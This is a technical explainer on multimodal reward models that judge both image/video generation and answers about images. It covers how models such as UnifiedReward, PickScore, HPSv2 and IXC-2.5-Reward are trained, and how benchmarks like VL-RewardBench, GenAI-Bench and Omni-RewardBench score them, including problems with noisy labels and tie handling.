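# Multimodal reward models that judge both generation and understanding

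## What multimodal reward models are and how they are tested

A multimodal reward model predicts which output people would prefer in tasks that involve images or video. It takes a request and one or more attempts at meeting it, and returns either a score or its choice of the better attempt. Developers use these judgments to train other AI systems and to choose among their outputs. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out that every data point in a public voting arena needs a human vote, which rules out quick iteration during model development. A reward model reduces this reliance on human votes by learning from a limited set of human comparisons and then making as many further comparisons itself as a training run needs.

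Most multimodal reward models judge only one kind of output, either generated pictures and videos or written answers about pictures and videos. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnifiedReward, which the paper describes as the first single model to judge both. The paper argues that the two skills should strengthen each other. Measurements of whether they do depend on how reward models work and on the tests used to score them.

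### What the verdicts are for

In the simplest use, ranking, a system produces several candidates and the reward model picks the one the user sees. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this can improve accuracy. The test used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small vision-language model (VLM), meaning a model that takes images or video together with text and writes text. It wrote eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-exam questions with images. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose among the eight, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%, with no change to the small model. GPT-4o is a general VLM that was only prompted for this role, with no special training as a reward model. Below, "judge" covers both trained reward models and general models used this way.

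Developers can improve the underlying model, which ranking leaves unchanged, by turning the reward model's verdicts into preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same input, with a label for the better one. UnifiedReward's developers sample several outputs for a prompt and have the reward model compare them two at a time. The reward model then scores each output, and the developers keep the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser as the pair.

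Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses such pairs to train a model, making the preferred output in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, both relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. The reward model is used only to build the pairs and does not run during DPO. Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, need a variant of DPO that compares how well the model predicts the noise in the preferred picture and in the rejected one.

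In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new outputs from the model being trained, and these scores are used to update that model throughout training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method. The model being trained produces a group of outputs for each input, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model.

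GRPO can also train reward models themselves. Their outputs are written verdicts, which a simple program can score by checking whether they match the human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO this way to train UnifiedReward-Think, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Understanding tasks and generation tasks

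The output of an understanding task is text. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo with the question "What is the attire of the kayaker?" and the answer "Yellow". The output of a generation task is an image or a video, such as a picture of a cat for the input "Generate an image of a cat".

The judge gets different inputs for understanding and generation. For the kayaker, it gets one photo, the question and two written answers, and must pick the better answer. For the cat, it gets one line of text and two pictures. Video works the same way, with clips instead of stills. Image editing counts as generation, but the judge also needs the original picture, because an edit can follow the instruction and still ruin something that should have stayed the same.

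Judging generation and judging understanding both involve checking words against a picture, so there is reason to hope that one model could learn both. But checking a written answer about a photo may also require a calculation or specialist knowledge. A generated picture has to look good as well as match its description, and there is no true photo to compare it with.

### From preferences to scores

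Human labels usually say only that one output beat another, while a training run often needs a number for each. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of people preferring output $a$ to output $b$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

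Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, by minimizing for each pair the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If a reward model gives the preferred picture 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference of 1.0 yields a predicted probability of about 0.73 for the human choice and a loss of about 0.31. If people had preferred the picture with the lower score, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31, so training would push hard to raise that picture's score relative to the other. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

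A discriminative reward model produces $r$ directly. Developers take a VLM, replace the part that writes text with a small scoring layer, and train the result with the loss above. A generative reward model keeps the text-writing part and gives its verdict as text. It may write only a single letter, "A" or "B", or it may first write out its reasoning in a long chain of thought (CoT).

A scoring layer is fast but gives no reasons for its score. A generative judge writes out its reasoning, which may or may not be true, and takes far more computation. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained both types on the same roughly 200,000 preference pairs, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter VLM, and added reasoning text from GPT-4o for the generative model. The generative model that reasoned at length scored higher than the scoring-layer model on Multimodal RewardBench (76.8% against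 70.0%) but lower on VL-RewardBench (71.4% against 75.6%). Its advantage on Multimodal RewardBench came mostly from judging code (79.6% against 49.3%) and spotting socially biased answers (99.6% against 42.9%). *BaseReward* continued with the scoring layer, partly because it takes less computation to run during reinforcement learning.

A judge can also work pairwise, picking the better of two outputs, or pointwise, rating one output alone. A discriminative model of the kind described above learns from pairs but scores one output at a time. A generative model can do either, depending on the prompt, and UnifiedReward has prompts for both.

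Which works better, comparing outputs in pairs or rating them individually, depends on whether one means the labels a reward model learns from or the verdicts it gives. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators compare videos in pairs and rate each video from 1 to 5. Models trained on the comparisons were consistently more accurate than models trained on the ratings, because annotators could often choose between two videos they had rated the same. Li and colleagues tested pointwise and pairwise verdicts in two versions of LLaVA-Critic, a reward model for written answers. The pointwise version scored 52.9% overall and the pairwise version 47.4%, though the pairwise version was stronger on reasoning questions.

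### Tests that use written answers

Five tests are common in papers on unified reward models. Each test gives the model pairs of outputs and measures how often it picks the one labeled as better. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Test | What the judge compares | Where the labels come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | Two written answers about an image | Existing preference labels and GPT-4o drafts, after a check by graduate students | 1,250 pairs |
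| Multimodal RewardBench (first version) | Two written answers about an image | Hired experts for about half, existing answer keys for the rest | 5,211 pairs |
| ShareGPTVideo | Two written answers about a video | ChatGPT, working from captions | About 17,000 pairs in the published training set |
| GenAI-Bench | Two images, two edited images or two videos | Votes by the public | About 1,700 image, 900 editing and 1,100 video votes |
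| VideoGen-RewardBench | Two videos | Hired annotators | 26,457 pairs |

Two newer benchmarks, Omni-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench 2, cover both understanding and generation.

VL-RewardBench is hard by design. For its general and hallucination questions (a hallucination here is a statement about something the image does not show), Li and colleagues ran four small VLMs as judges over a large pool of pairs and kept only the 3,785 that all four got wrong. The graduate students then removed pairs that were mislabeled or ambiguous, leaving 932. The other 318 pairs test reasoning and were not filtered this way. Commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and the students checked them.

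A judge can therefore score well below 50% on the filtered part and still be no worse than chance in ordinary use. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models in the filter, scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs. When the researchers drew pairs at random instead, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. The difficult pairs do seem useful for comparing judges. Across six judges, accuracy on the benchmark correlated at above 0.9 with the improvement each judge produced when it chose among eight candidate answers, though six is a small sample.

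The pairs are unevenly split, with 749 about hallucination, 318 about reasoning and 183 general ones, so papers report two averages. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that the judge gets right. Macro accuracy is the plain average of the three category scores, which gives the 183 general pairs as much weight as the 749 about hallucination. GPT-4o scored 49.1% on general pairs, 67.6% on hallucination and 70.5% on reasoning, for a macro accuracy of 62.4% and an overall accuracy of 65.8%. The two averages can rank models differently. GPT-4o-mini trails Llama-3.2-11B on overall accuracy (41.5% to 42.9%) but leads it on macro accuracy (44.8% to 42.8%), so one paper's overall figure can't be meaningfully compared with another's macro figure.

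*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a wider range of areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. For the 2,421 pairs of long answers in the general, knowledge and mathematics parts, the researchers hired specialists through Surge AI at $250 an hour, including people with expertise in each of 30 college subjects, and three annotators looked at each example. For the 2,790 pairs in the coding, safety and short-question parts, they relied on correct answers already in the source datasets. The best judges at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy.

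Scores below chance occur here too, for a different reason. One part shows a photo of a person and asks a question such as whether the person is rich or poor, where the right response is that it is impossible to tell from the photo. Llama-3.2-11B chose that response only 20.9% of the time because it usually picked the biased answer. Another part, 500 pairs about hateful memes, is missing from the public release for licensing reasons. The public version therefore has 4,711 pairs, and total scores on it are not strictly comparable with the original ones.

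The ShareGPTVideo labels involve no human preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid paying for human labels, which they put at $3,000 per 10,000 examples in earlier work. They had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write a detailed caption for each video from ten of its frames. ChatGPT then scored a model's answer to a question from 1 to 5, using the caption and a reference answer. Each preference pair consisted of a preferred answer that scored 3 or more and a rejected answer that scored below 3. The scoring cost under $20.

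ChatGPT judged the answers from video captions, without seeing the videos. When GPT-4V judged from the frames instead, it agreed with ChatGPT on a little over 70% of preferences, excluding ties. A high score on this test therefore shows that a reward model has learned to match ChatGPT's caption-based judgments, which may differ from those of people who watch the videos. UnifiedReward's training data include 17,000 pairs from the same source, so it has already been trained on this labeller's preferences.

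### Tests that use images and video

GenAI-Bench is built from votes cast on GenAI-Arena, a public website described in *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types a prompt, sees the outputs of two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the left, the right, a tie, or "both are bad". The researchers removed unsafe prompts with an automatic filter and released the remaining votes as a test. The video part has grown or changed since, and Liu and colleagues count 1,891 pairs in the version they used.

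In the original scoring, a judge has to choose the correct label out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4o averaged 49.19%, roughly double the chance level. Later papers usually drop the ties and "both bad" votes, which raises the chance level to 50%, and results in the 70s are normal. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable, even though they are reported under the same benchmark name.

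Liu and colleagues built VideoGen-RewardBench to test reward models on videos from newer generators. The videos in GenAI-Bench last 2 to 2.5 seconds and come mostly from older models, while those in VideoGen-RewardBench last 4 to 6 seconds and come from 12 newer ones. Three annotators judged each pair on visual quality, motion quality, match with the text and overall quality, and another reviewer settled disagreements. VideoScore, a reward model trained mostly on older videos, scores 71.69% on the clear-cut GenAI-Bench pairs but 50.22% on the new ones, which is about chance. The benchmark remains in use, and *RewardVerse* (September 2026), a video reward model, reports results on it.

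Annotators often see no difference between two videos, so evaluators can measure accuracy with or without ties. Accuracy without ties, which papers on unified reward models label "diff", counts only the pairs with a winner, so random guessing scores 50%. Accuracy with ties, labelled "tau", includes a tie as a third possible outcome. Most reward models give each video a score and almost never give two videos exactly the same one, so evaluators have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. They try every possible threshold and report the highest accuracy.

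"Tau" scores are therefore hard to interpret, because the chance level changes with the share of ties. On VideoGen-RewardBench, random scoring gets 41.86% for overall quality and 59.07% for motion quality. A random scorer can reach 59.07% only with a threshold so wide that every pair counts as a tie, so annotators must have labeled about 59% of the motion pairs as ties. VisionReward, another reward model, gets 59.03% for motion quality, which is no better than chance. It gets 60.98% on the pairs with a winner, so it has some ability to judge motion.

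Ties also matter in training. The basic Bradley-Terry model does not account for them, so Liu and colleagues added a tie as a third outcome, with a setting for how readily the model predicts one. For visual quality, this raised accuracy from 52.33% to 60.52% when ties were included, but lowered it from 77.10% to 76.31% on pairs with a winner.

### Wrong labels in GenAI-Bench

Public votes are inexpensive to collect but somewhat unreliable. Jiang and colleagues reviewed a sample of 350 votes themselves, set aside 47 for unsafe content or technical faults, and judged the remaining 303. They found 76.24% clearly reasonable, 16.83% debatable and 6.93% wrong. They took this as a sign of high quality, and it is for a public website. But the wrong and debatable votes are a limitation when they serve as labels in a test on which rival models score a point or two apart.

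Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found errors in the image-generation part of GenAI-Bench while testing their own reward model for images in *RubricRM*. Some pairs had the wrong images attached, and others had plainly wrong labels. The researchers asked three experts to label the pairs again and kept a pair only if all three agreed with the original vote. The remaining pairs make up GenAI-Bench-Verified.

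Every judge tested scores higher on the verified set. Gemini 3.1 Pro goes from 73.9% to 84.8%, and GPT-5.4 from 64.2% to 74.2%. Removing errors can explain only part of the rise, because requiring unanimity also makes the set easier by removing close calls, where good judges lose points for legitimate reasons.

More importantly, the order of the models changes. On the original votes, a recent 9-billion-parameter version of UnifiedReward leads HPSv2, an older reward model that judges only images, by 69.2% to 68.8%. On the verified pairs, HPSv2 leads by 78.1% to 72.8%. So a lead of less than a point on GenAI-Bench is weak evidence that a unified model judges images better than a single-task one.

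## Single-task reward models and how they do outside their task

Researchers built reward models for images and for written answers separately, starting from different kinds of networks. The image reward models of 2023 adapted small networks that match images with captions. LLaVA-Critic (2024) and its main successors for written answers adapted complete VLMs.

### Models that judge pictures and videos

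PickScore is a typical early reward model for images. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023, *Pick-a-Pic*) collected its training data through a website where people typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose the better one or called a tie. The site then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again. The training set holds 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 people.

PickScore takes one prompt and one picture. It starts from CLIP, a pair of networks that had already learned from images and captions on the internet. The text network turns the prompt $x$ into a vector (a list of numbers), and the image network turns the picture $y$ into a vector of the same length. The score is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, times a learned constant $T$:

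$$s(x, y) = E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y) \cdot T$$

Training follows the Bradley-Terry rule, except that a tie pulls the two scores together. The model gives each picture a single score. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

PickScore scored 70.5% on user choices held back from training, compared with 60.8% for CLIP without the extra training. The scoring gives half a point when only the user or only the model calls a tie, so random guessing scores 56.8%. People who judged the same pairs scored 68.0%, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the prompt writer had in mind.

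*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) trains HPSv2 in nearly the same way on a larger dataset, HPDv2, which has 798,090 choices by hired annotators. The pictures come from nine generators and also include real photographs. HPSv2 matched 83.3% of the choices in the dataset's test set, close to the 85.0% that a single annotator scored against the annotators' average ranking. Its accuracy depended heavily on which generators made the pictures. It was 98.8% when Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with GLIDE, a much weaker model, and 72.0% when two versions of Stable Diffusion were compared. A successor, *HPSv3* (2025), adds newer generators and high-quality photographs to the training data.

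*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces CLIP with BLIP. The model combines picture and text features before a small scoring layer produces the score, whereas CLIP processes the picture and text separately until the final multiplication. The training data are smaller, with 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, but the annotators rated each picture on text match, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the pictures. With the same data, BLIP gave 65.1% accuracy and CLIP 63.0%.

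Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, wanted a score that people could inspect. They trained a VLM to answer yes-or-no questions about a picture or video, and the score adds up the weights of the questions answered "yes":

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \mathbb{1}[A_i = \text{yes}]$$

VisionReward consists of two models, one for images that starts from CogVLM2 and one for video that starts from CogVLM2-Video. The image model has 61 questions and the video model has 64, and each has its own weights. Annotators supplied about 5 million answers for training, and the researchers then fitted the weights $w_i$ to human choices between pairs.

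### Models that judge written answers

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) made *LLaVA-Critic* by fine-tuning a VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, on 113,000 examples of judging. Each example contains an image, a question, one or two answers and instructions for judging them. LLaVA-Critic scores a single answer or chooses between two, and gives its reasons. Most of the labels came from AI models. GPT-4o scored all 72,782 single answers, and only about 15,000 of the 40,100 pairs have human preference labels.

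*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns a 7-billion-parameter VLM into a reward model, IXC-2.5-Reward, that outputs a numerical score. The input is a question, usually with an image or video, followed by one answer. A vision encoder converts the image into a form that the language model can process together with the text. The language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a scoring layer turns the average of these vectors into the score. The researchers trained only the language model and the scoring layer, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

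The training data combine existing preference datasets with new pairs on subjects such as documents, mathematics and video. To make the new pairs, Zang and colleagues took questions that already had a good answer and used the original VLM to write several more answers. For general questions and documents, GPT-4o picked out answers that were worse than the existing one. For mathematics and instruction following, a program checked the new answers against the known solution. The researchers also dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer, so the model would not learn to reward length.

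On VL-RewardBench, IXC-2.5-Reward matched GPT-4o's overall accuracy and had higher macro accuracy (70.0% vs. 62.4%). Its lead came entirely from the general pairs, where it scored 84.7% and GPT-4o scored 49.1%. GPT-4o did better on hallucination and reasoning. Zang and colleagues attribute the gap on general pairs to generative judges often rating these difficult pairs as ties, which a model that outputs a number almost never does.

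Two other single-task models from 2025 took opposite approaches. *R1-Reward* (2025) describes a model that reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with the number of the better answer. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning and added a reward for verdicts that agree with its reasoning. BaseReward, from Zhang and colleagues, uses a scoring layer, and much of its gain came from the design of that layer. Overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 71.2% with a single linear layer, 76.5% with two layers separated by a nonlinear function, and 71.4% with three layers. The researchers also trained the final model on preferences between answers to text-only questions, which they found can improve judgments about images.

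### Why developers specialized

The simplest explanation for this specialization is that researchers collected preferences for pictures and written answers separately. The Pick-a-Pic website could produce only choices between pictures, and LLaVA-Critic's sources contained only written answers. This made specialization the easy choice, but developers often combine datasets and could have trained one model on both kinds. Zang and colleagues used eleven existing datasets, all with written answers, and could have added the picture preferences in HPDv2, which had been public since 2023. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained on both HPDv2 and written answers in *Omni-Reward*.

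The input format was a harder limit for PickScore and HPSv2, which accept one text and one picture. To judge an answer about a photo, a user would have to join the question and answer into one text, and the score would then reflect how well that text fits the photo. A wrong answer can fit quite well. For example, two descriptions of a small train in LLaVA-Critic's training data differ mainly in whether it has four cars or six. Image editing is also awkward to judge because these models have no input for the original picture. VLMs avoid both problems because they can take several images and any text. However, VisionReward starts from VLMs and still judges only pictures and videos, so input format cannot be the only reason reward models were limited to one task.

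Many written answers are also too long for the older models. HPSv2 accepts at most 77 tokens. In Omni-RewardBench, which Jin and colleagues built, image-generation prompts average 18 tokens, while answers about images average 105 and answers about videos 133. These counts come from another model's tokenizer and are approximate for HPSv2, but the average answer would not fit even without its question. Length can't explain every failure on understanding tasks, though, because a one-word answer such as "Yellow" would fit easily.

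A more fundamental difference is in what counts as better. HPDv2's instructions told annotators to rank a better-looking picture above one that matched the prompt more closely. In one example, where the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, a clean picture of a cat with elf-like ears ranks above a blurred and distorted one. Annotators were to rely on the prompt mainly when two pictures looked about equally good. In IXC-2.5-Reward's mathematics data, by contrast, an answer that did not match the known solution was the worse one, however well written.

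Even picture datasets differ in how much beauty affects the choices. On HPDv2, a model that rates only a picture's beauty, without seeing the prompt, matched 76.8% of the choices, while CLIP, which measures how well the picture fits the prompt, matched 65.1%. On Pick-a-Pic, the beauty model scored 56.8%, no better than chance, and CLIP scored 60.8%. The difference may be because Pick-a-Pic's users were judging pictures they had asked for themselves.

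Training on human preferences between images can make a model less attentive to whether an image matches its prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier pictures than CLIP did, sometimes ones that were less faithful to the prompt. *Human Preference Score* (2023), which introduced HPSv2's predecessor, reports a similar shift toward aesthetic quality. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that such models lose the general ability of CLIP and BLIP to label images. Larger networks and flexible inputs do not remove this conflict. A model that judges both generation and understanding has to learn when to consider aesthetics and when to judge only factual accuracy.

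Finally, the tests gave developers little reason to look beyond one task. Jin and colleagues list nine earlier benchmarks that involve images or video, and eight cover only generation or only understanding. The exception, AlignAnything, mainly evaluates the models that reward models help to train. Xu and colleagues tested VisionReward only on pictures and videos, and Zhang and colleagues tested BaseReward only on written answers, so neither paper could have revealed a weakness on the other task.

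### Picture models on video

For a reward model trained on images, the closest new task is judging video. Xu and colleagues compared PickScore with VisionReward on two sets of generated videos, excluding ties. On GenAI-Bench, PickScore scored 75.4% and VisionReward 74.4%, although PickScore had never trained on video. On MonetBench, which the VisionReward team built, PickScore scored 61.6% and VisionReward 72.1%.

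An image model processes frames separately, so it cannot detect faults in motion. This matters less on GenAI-Bench, whose clips are very short. But the gap on MonetBench probably overstates the benefit of training on video, because most of VisionReward's training videos come from the same three generators as MonetBench's videos.

### Specialists on Omni-RewardBench

Jin and colleagues tested specialists from both families on Omni-RewardBench, where each comparison comes with a written criterion, such as whether a character's face is symmetrical. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with ties and then without. The bottom row is a judge that picks a side at random and never calls a tie. Its scores with ties are calculated from the share of ties implied by the published percentages.

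| Judge | Answers about images | Answers about videos | Text-to-image | Text-to-video | Image editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 43.56 / 53.49 | 46.95 / 54.47 | 60.12 / 69.61 | 66.92 / 75.97 | 51.53 / 57.49 |
| HPSv2 | 45.27 / 55.12 | 44.70 / 51.58 | 63.85 / 73.70 | 64.65 / 73.61 | 55.02 / 60.87 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 52.65 / 64.19 | 65.69 / 74.74 | 45.19 / 51.47 | 61.25 / 68.24 | 9.61 / 56.04 |
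| Random choice | 40.7 / 50 | 42.9 / 50 | 43.3 / 50 | 44.0 / 50 | 45.2 / 50 |

PickScore and HPSv2 do well on generated pictures. With ties excluded, PickScore matches GPT-4o at 69.61%, and HPSv2 has the highest score of any model tested. HPSv2 may have an advantage, though, because some of the prompts and pictures come from HPDv2. Both models also do well on text-to-video, which is consistent with the GenAI-Bench result.

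PickScore and HPSv2 perform close to chance when judging written answers. On the image comparisons that have a winner, about 430 in total, PickScore scores 53.49% and HPSv2 55.12%, while a random judge would usually score between 45% and 55%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same two answers often appear several times with different criteria.

IXC-2.5-Reward has roughly the opposite profile. It scores 64.19% on answers about images and 74.74% on answers about videos, but 51.47% on generated pictures, which is about chance. However, it scores 68.24% on generated videos, even though its training included no choices between them. One possible reason is that the video prompts are short, about ten tokens on average, and the videos come from older generators that may miss the prompt in obvious ways, which a model trained to check answers against videos could detect.

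Even at judging answers about images, its own task, IXC-2.5-Reward scores well below GPT-4o, which gets 75.58%. On VL-RewardBench, it matched or beat GPT-4o, depending on which average is used. The written criteria may explain some of the difference, because a general-purpose model can follow a new instruction more easily than a model that has learned one broad idea of a good answer.

These scores do not measure transfer, the change in accuracy on one task caused by training on another. Measuring transfer would require testing the same model before and after reward training, and the results include no scores for the VLM that IXC-2.5-Reward was built on. Training on written answers may have made the model worse at judging pictures, or it may have been poor at this before the training.

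### The 9.61% score on image editing

IXC-2.5-Reward's score of 9.61% on image editing, with ties included, almost certainly reflects an error in how the test handled ties rather than a complete failure by the model. The editing part has 229 comparisons, and the published percentages imply that 207 have a winner and 22 are ties. A judge that called every comparison a tie would be right on 22 of 229, which is 9.61%.

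Without ties, the same model scores 56.04%, or 116 correct out of 207. Jin and colleagues state that they report accuracy at the best tie threshold for models that output numbers. A threshold of zero would keep all 116 correct choices and give at least 50.7% with ties, so the reported 9.61% is inconsistent with their rule.

A model that fails to give usable verdicts should score low whether or not ties count. Qwen2-VL-7B, a general VLM, may be one, since it scores 10.04% on editing with ties and 12.08% without. IXC-2.5-Reward scores very low only when ties count.

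The error also affects the overall ranking. IXC-2.5-Reward's reported average with ties, over the seven tasks it could take, is 48.20%, below PickScore's 53.04% and HPSv2's 54.02%. Replacing 9.61% with 50.7% raises its average to about 54.1%, level with HPSv2. It still appears weak at judging edits. With only 207 comparisons, 56.04% is within the range that random guessing would often produce, and HPSv2 scores 60.87% even though it can't take the original picture as a separate input.

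## UnifiedReward: one model trained to judge four tasks

UnifiedReward is a single VLM that judges generated images, generated videos, answers about images and answers about videos. Wang and colleagues released it in March 2025 and revised their paper in February 2026. They expected training on one task to help with the others. A model that interprets images better should be better at checking whether a generated picture matches its prompt, and a model that judges single pictures well should also judge video frames well. UnifiedReward outscores most of the single-task models they compared it with. But they also trained it on more data than the single-task versions they made for comparison, so it isn't obvious how much of its advantage comes from transfer between tasks.

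### Training data

Wang and colleagues combined eight existing datasets into about 236,000 examples, without collecting new labels. Some examples are preference pairs, and the rest are single outputs with a rating.

For generated images, most of the pairs come from HPD, which contains 700,000 votes between two models' pictures for the same prompt. It is separate from the HPDv2 data used to train HPSv2. The researchers treated the picture with more votes as the better one. Open-Image-Preferences supplied ready-made pairs. EvalMuse has several pictures for each of its 4,000 prompts. At least three people rated each picture from 1 to 5 and marked which elements of the prompt appeared in it. The researchers used each picture's average rating as a score for the model to learn, and paired the pictures with the highest and lowest averages for each prompt.

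VideoFeedback and LiFT-HRA contain people's ratings of generated videos, and LiFT-HRA adds a reason for each rating. The only pairs of videos come from VideoDPO, which ranks videos by an automatic score for visual quality and match with the prompt. The written answers come from two datasets described earlier, LLaVA-Critic's for images and ShareGPTVideo for videos.

| What the model judges | Preference pairs | Single ratings | Who or what made the labels |
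|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | HPD 25,600; Open-Image-Preferences 7,400; EvalMuse 3,000 | EvalMuse 32,700 | People |
| Answers about images | LLaVA-Critic 25,000 | LLaVA-Critic 25,000 | GPT-4V and people (pairs), GPT-4o (ratings) |
| Generated videos | VideoDPO 10,000 | VideoFeedback 36,600; LiFT-HRA 20,000 | Automatic score (pairs), people (ratings) |
| Answers about videos | ShareGPTVideo 17,000 | ShareGPTVideo 34,000 | ChatGPT |

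Wang and colleagues call this a human preference dataset, but at least 40% of the labels came from AI models or automatic scores. These include all the video-answer labels from Zhang and colleagues and all the LLaVA-Critic ratings from Xiong and colleagues. LLaVA-Critic has only about 15,000 human-labeled pairs, so at least 10,000 of the 25,000 pairs used here must also have AI labels. People labeled most of the generation data, while AI models labeled most of the understanding data, so an experiment that adds one kind of task to the other also changes whose preferences the model learns.

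Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 of the ShareGPTVideo pairs for testing and trained on the other 16,000, although their data table lists all 17,000. The table also lists 34,000 ratings, which is two for each of the 17,000 pairs. If that count is accurate, the training data included ratings of the test answers, which would make the test easier for every version trained on this dataset.

### Prompts and training

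UnifiedReward's prompt gives it different criteria for each task, whereas PickScore and HPSv2 apply one fixed standard to every image. For two generated images, the prompt includes the caption, and the criteria are how well each image matches it and how good each image looks. For two answers about a video, the prompt lists five factors: accuracy about objects, their relationships and their attributes, plus helpfulness and ethical concerns.

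The prompt specifies whether the model should consider an image's appearance at all, which partly addresses the conflict between beauty and accuracy. But the model has to learn from the labels how to weigh the two when a beautiful image misses part of its caption.

The *Unified-Reward-7B* model card on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, has a sample input that shows the format for judging answers about images. It includes a picture of a handwritten seven, a question about what the picture shows, and two answers. One answer describes a sketch of a line in the shape of a cross, and the other correctly describes a handwritten number seven. The model has to choose the better answer and explain its choice.

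The researchers worded the verdict for every pair the same way, as a sentence stating that one image, video or response is better than the other, but they left the ratings on their original scales. Generated images are rated from 1 to 5, and generated videos from 1 to 4 on each of five qualities and then overall. With the model card's prompt, answers about images are scored out of 100. Scores can therefore be compared only within the same task.

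UnifiedReward has no scoring layer and does not use the Bradley-Terry loss. It learns to write the correct verdict with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models to predict text. For an input $x$ and a correct verdict made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum covers only the verdict, so the model isn't trained to predict the prompt or the outputs it is judging. As a result, it doesn't learn to imitate those outputs, good or bad.

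Once the model has learned the sentence pattern, almost all the loss on a bare verdict comes from the token that names the winner. If the first picture is better and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.73, the loss is about 0.31, the same as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example. But here the probability isn't computed from a score for each output, so nothing makes the choices consistent. The model could pick A over B, B over C and C over A, or pick a different winner when the two outputs swap places. For VL-RewardBench, the researchers shuffled the answers so that a bias toward the first one would not distort the score.

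Cross-entropy also ignores the distance between ratings. If the correct rating is 5, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to "5", not on whether the rest goes to 4 or 1.

When a dataset includes reasons, the model also learns to generate them. In LLaVA-Critic's pairs, the reason comes after the verdict, so generating it cannot improve the verdict.

UnifiedReward is built on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, as is the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic. The two judges differ mainly in their training data, so LLaVA-Critic is a useful comparison.

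### Scores against single-task models

UnifiedReward judged generated pictures and videos more accurately than every specialist that Wang and colleagues tested. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with ties and then without. Liu and colleagues trained VideoReward on 182,000 human comparisons of videos, and LiFT-Critic is a video judge trained on LiFT-HRA.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench images | GenAI-Bench videos | VideoGen-RewardBench |
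|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 53.2 / 67.2 | | |
| HPSv2 | 51.6 / 68.4 | | |
| ImageReward | 47.8 / 65.0 | | |
| VisionReward | 46.8 / 66.4 | 52.1 / 73.1 | 57.4 / 68.2 |
| VideoScore | | 46.2 / 70.6 | 42.1 / 49.9 |
| LiFT-Critic | | 41.2 / 60.1 | 40.6 / 58.3 |
| VideoReward | | 50.2 / 73.3 | 60.1 / 73.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 54.8 / 70.9 | 60.7 / 77.2 | 66.6 / 79.3 |

UnifiedReward's most impressive result is on VideoGen-RewardBench, a benchmark built by VideoReward's own developers. It beat VideoReward there by 5.4 points, although its training data included only 10,000 video pairs. The benchmark has more than 26,000 pairs, so a lead this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test pairs.

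UnifiedReward's lead in judging generated images is less secure. It is 2.5 points ahead of HPSv2 on a test with at most 1,700 votes, some of them wrong. When Kan and colleagues removed the doubtful votes, a later version of UnifiedReward fell behind HPSv2.

In judging answers about images, UnifiedReward reached a macro accuracy of 66.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 46.6% for LLaVA-Critic and 62.4% for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues did not include IXC-2.5-Reward, the strongest specialist available at the time, which had scored 70.0%. *Learning What Matters* (2026), a paper about another reward model for written answers, lists IXC-2.5-Reward ahead of UnifiedReward on both VL-RewardBench (68.6% to 66.6%) and Multimodal RewardBench (66.6% to 61.6%). IXC-2.5-Reward also used less compute, taking 0.27 GPU-hours to judge all of VL-RewardBench, compared with 0.40 for UnifiedReward.

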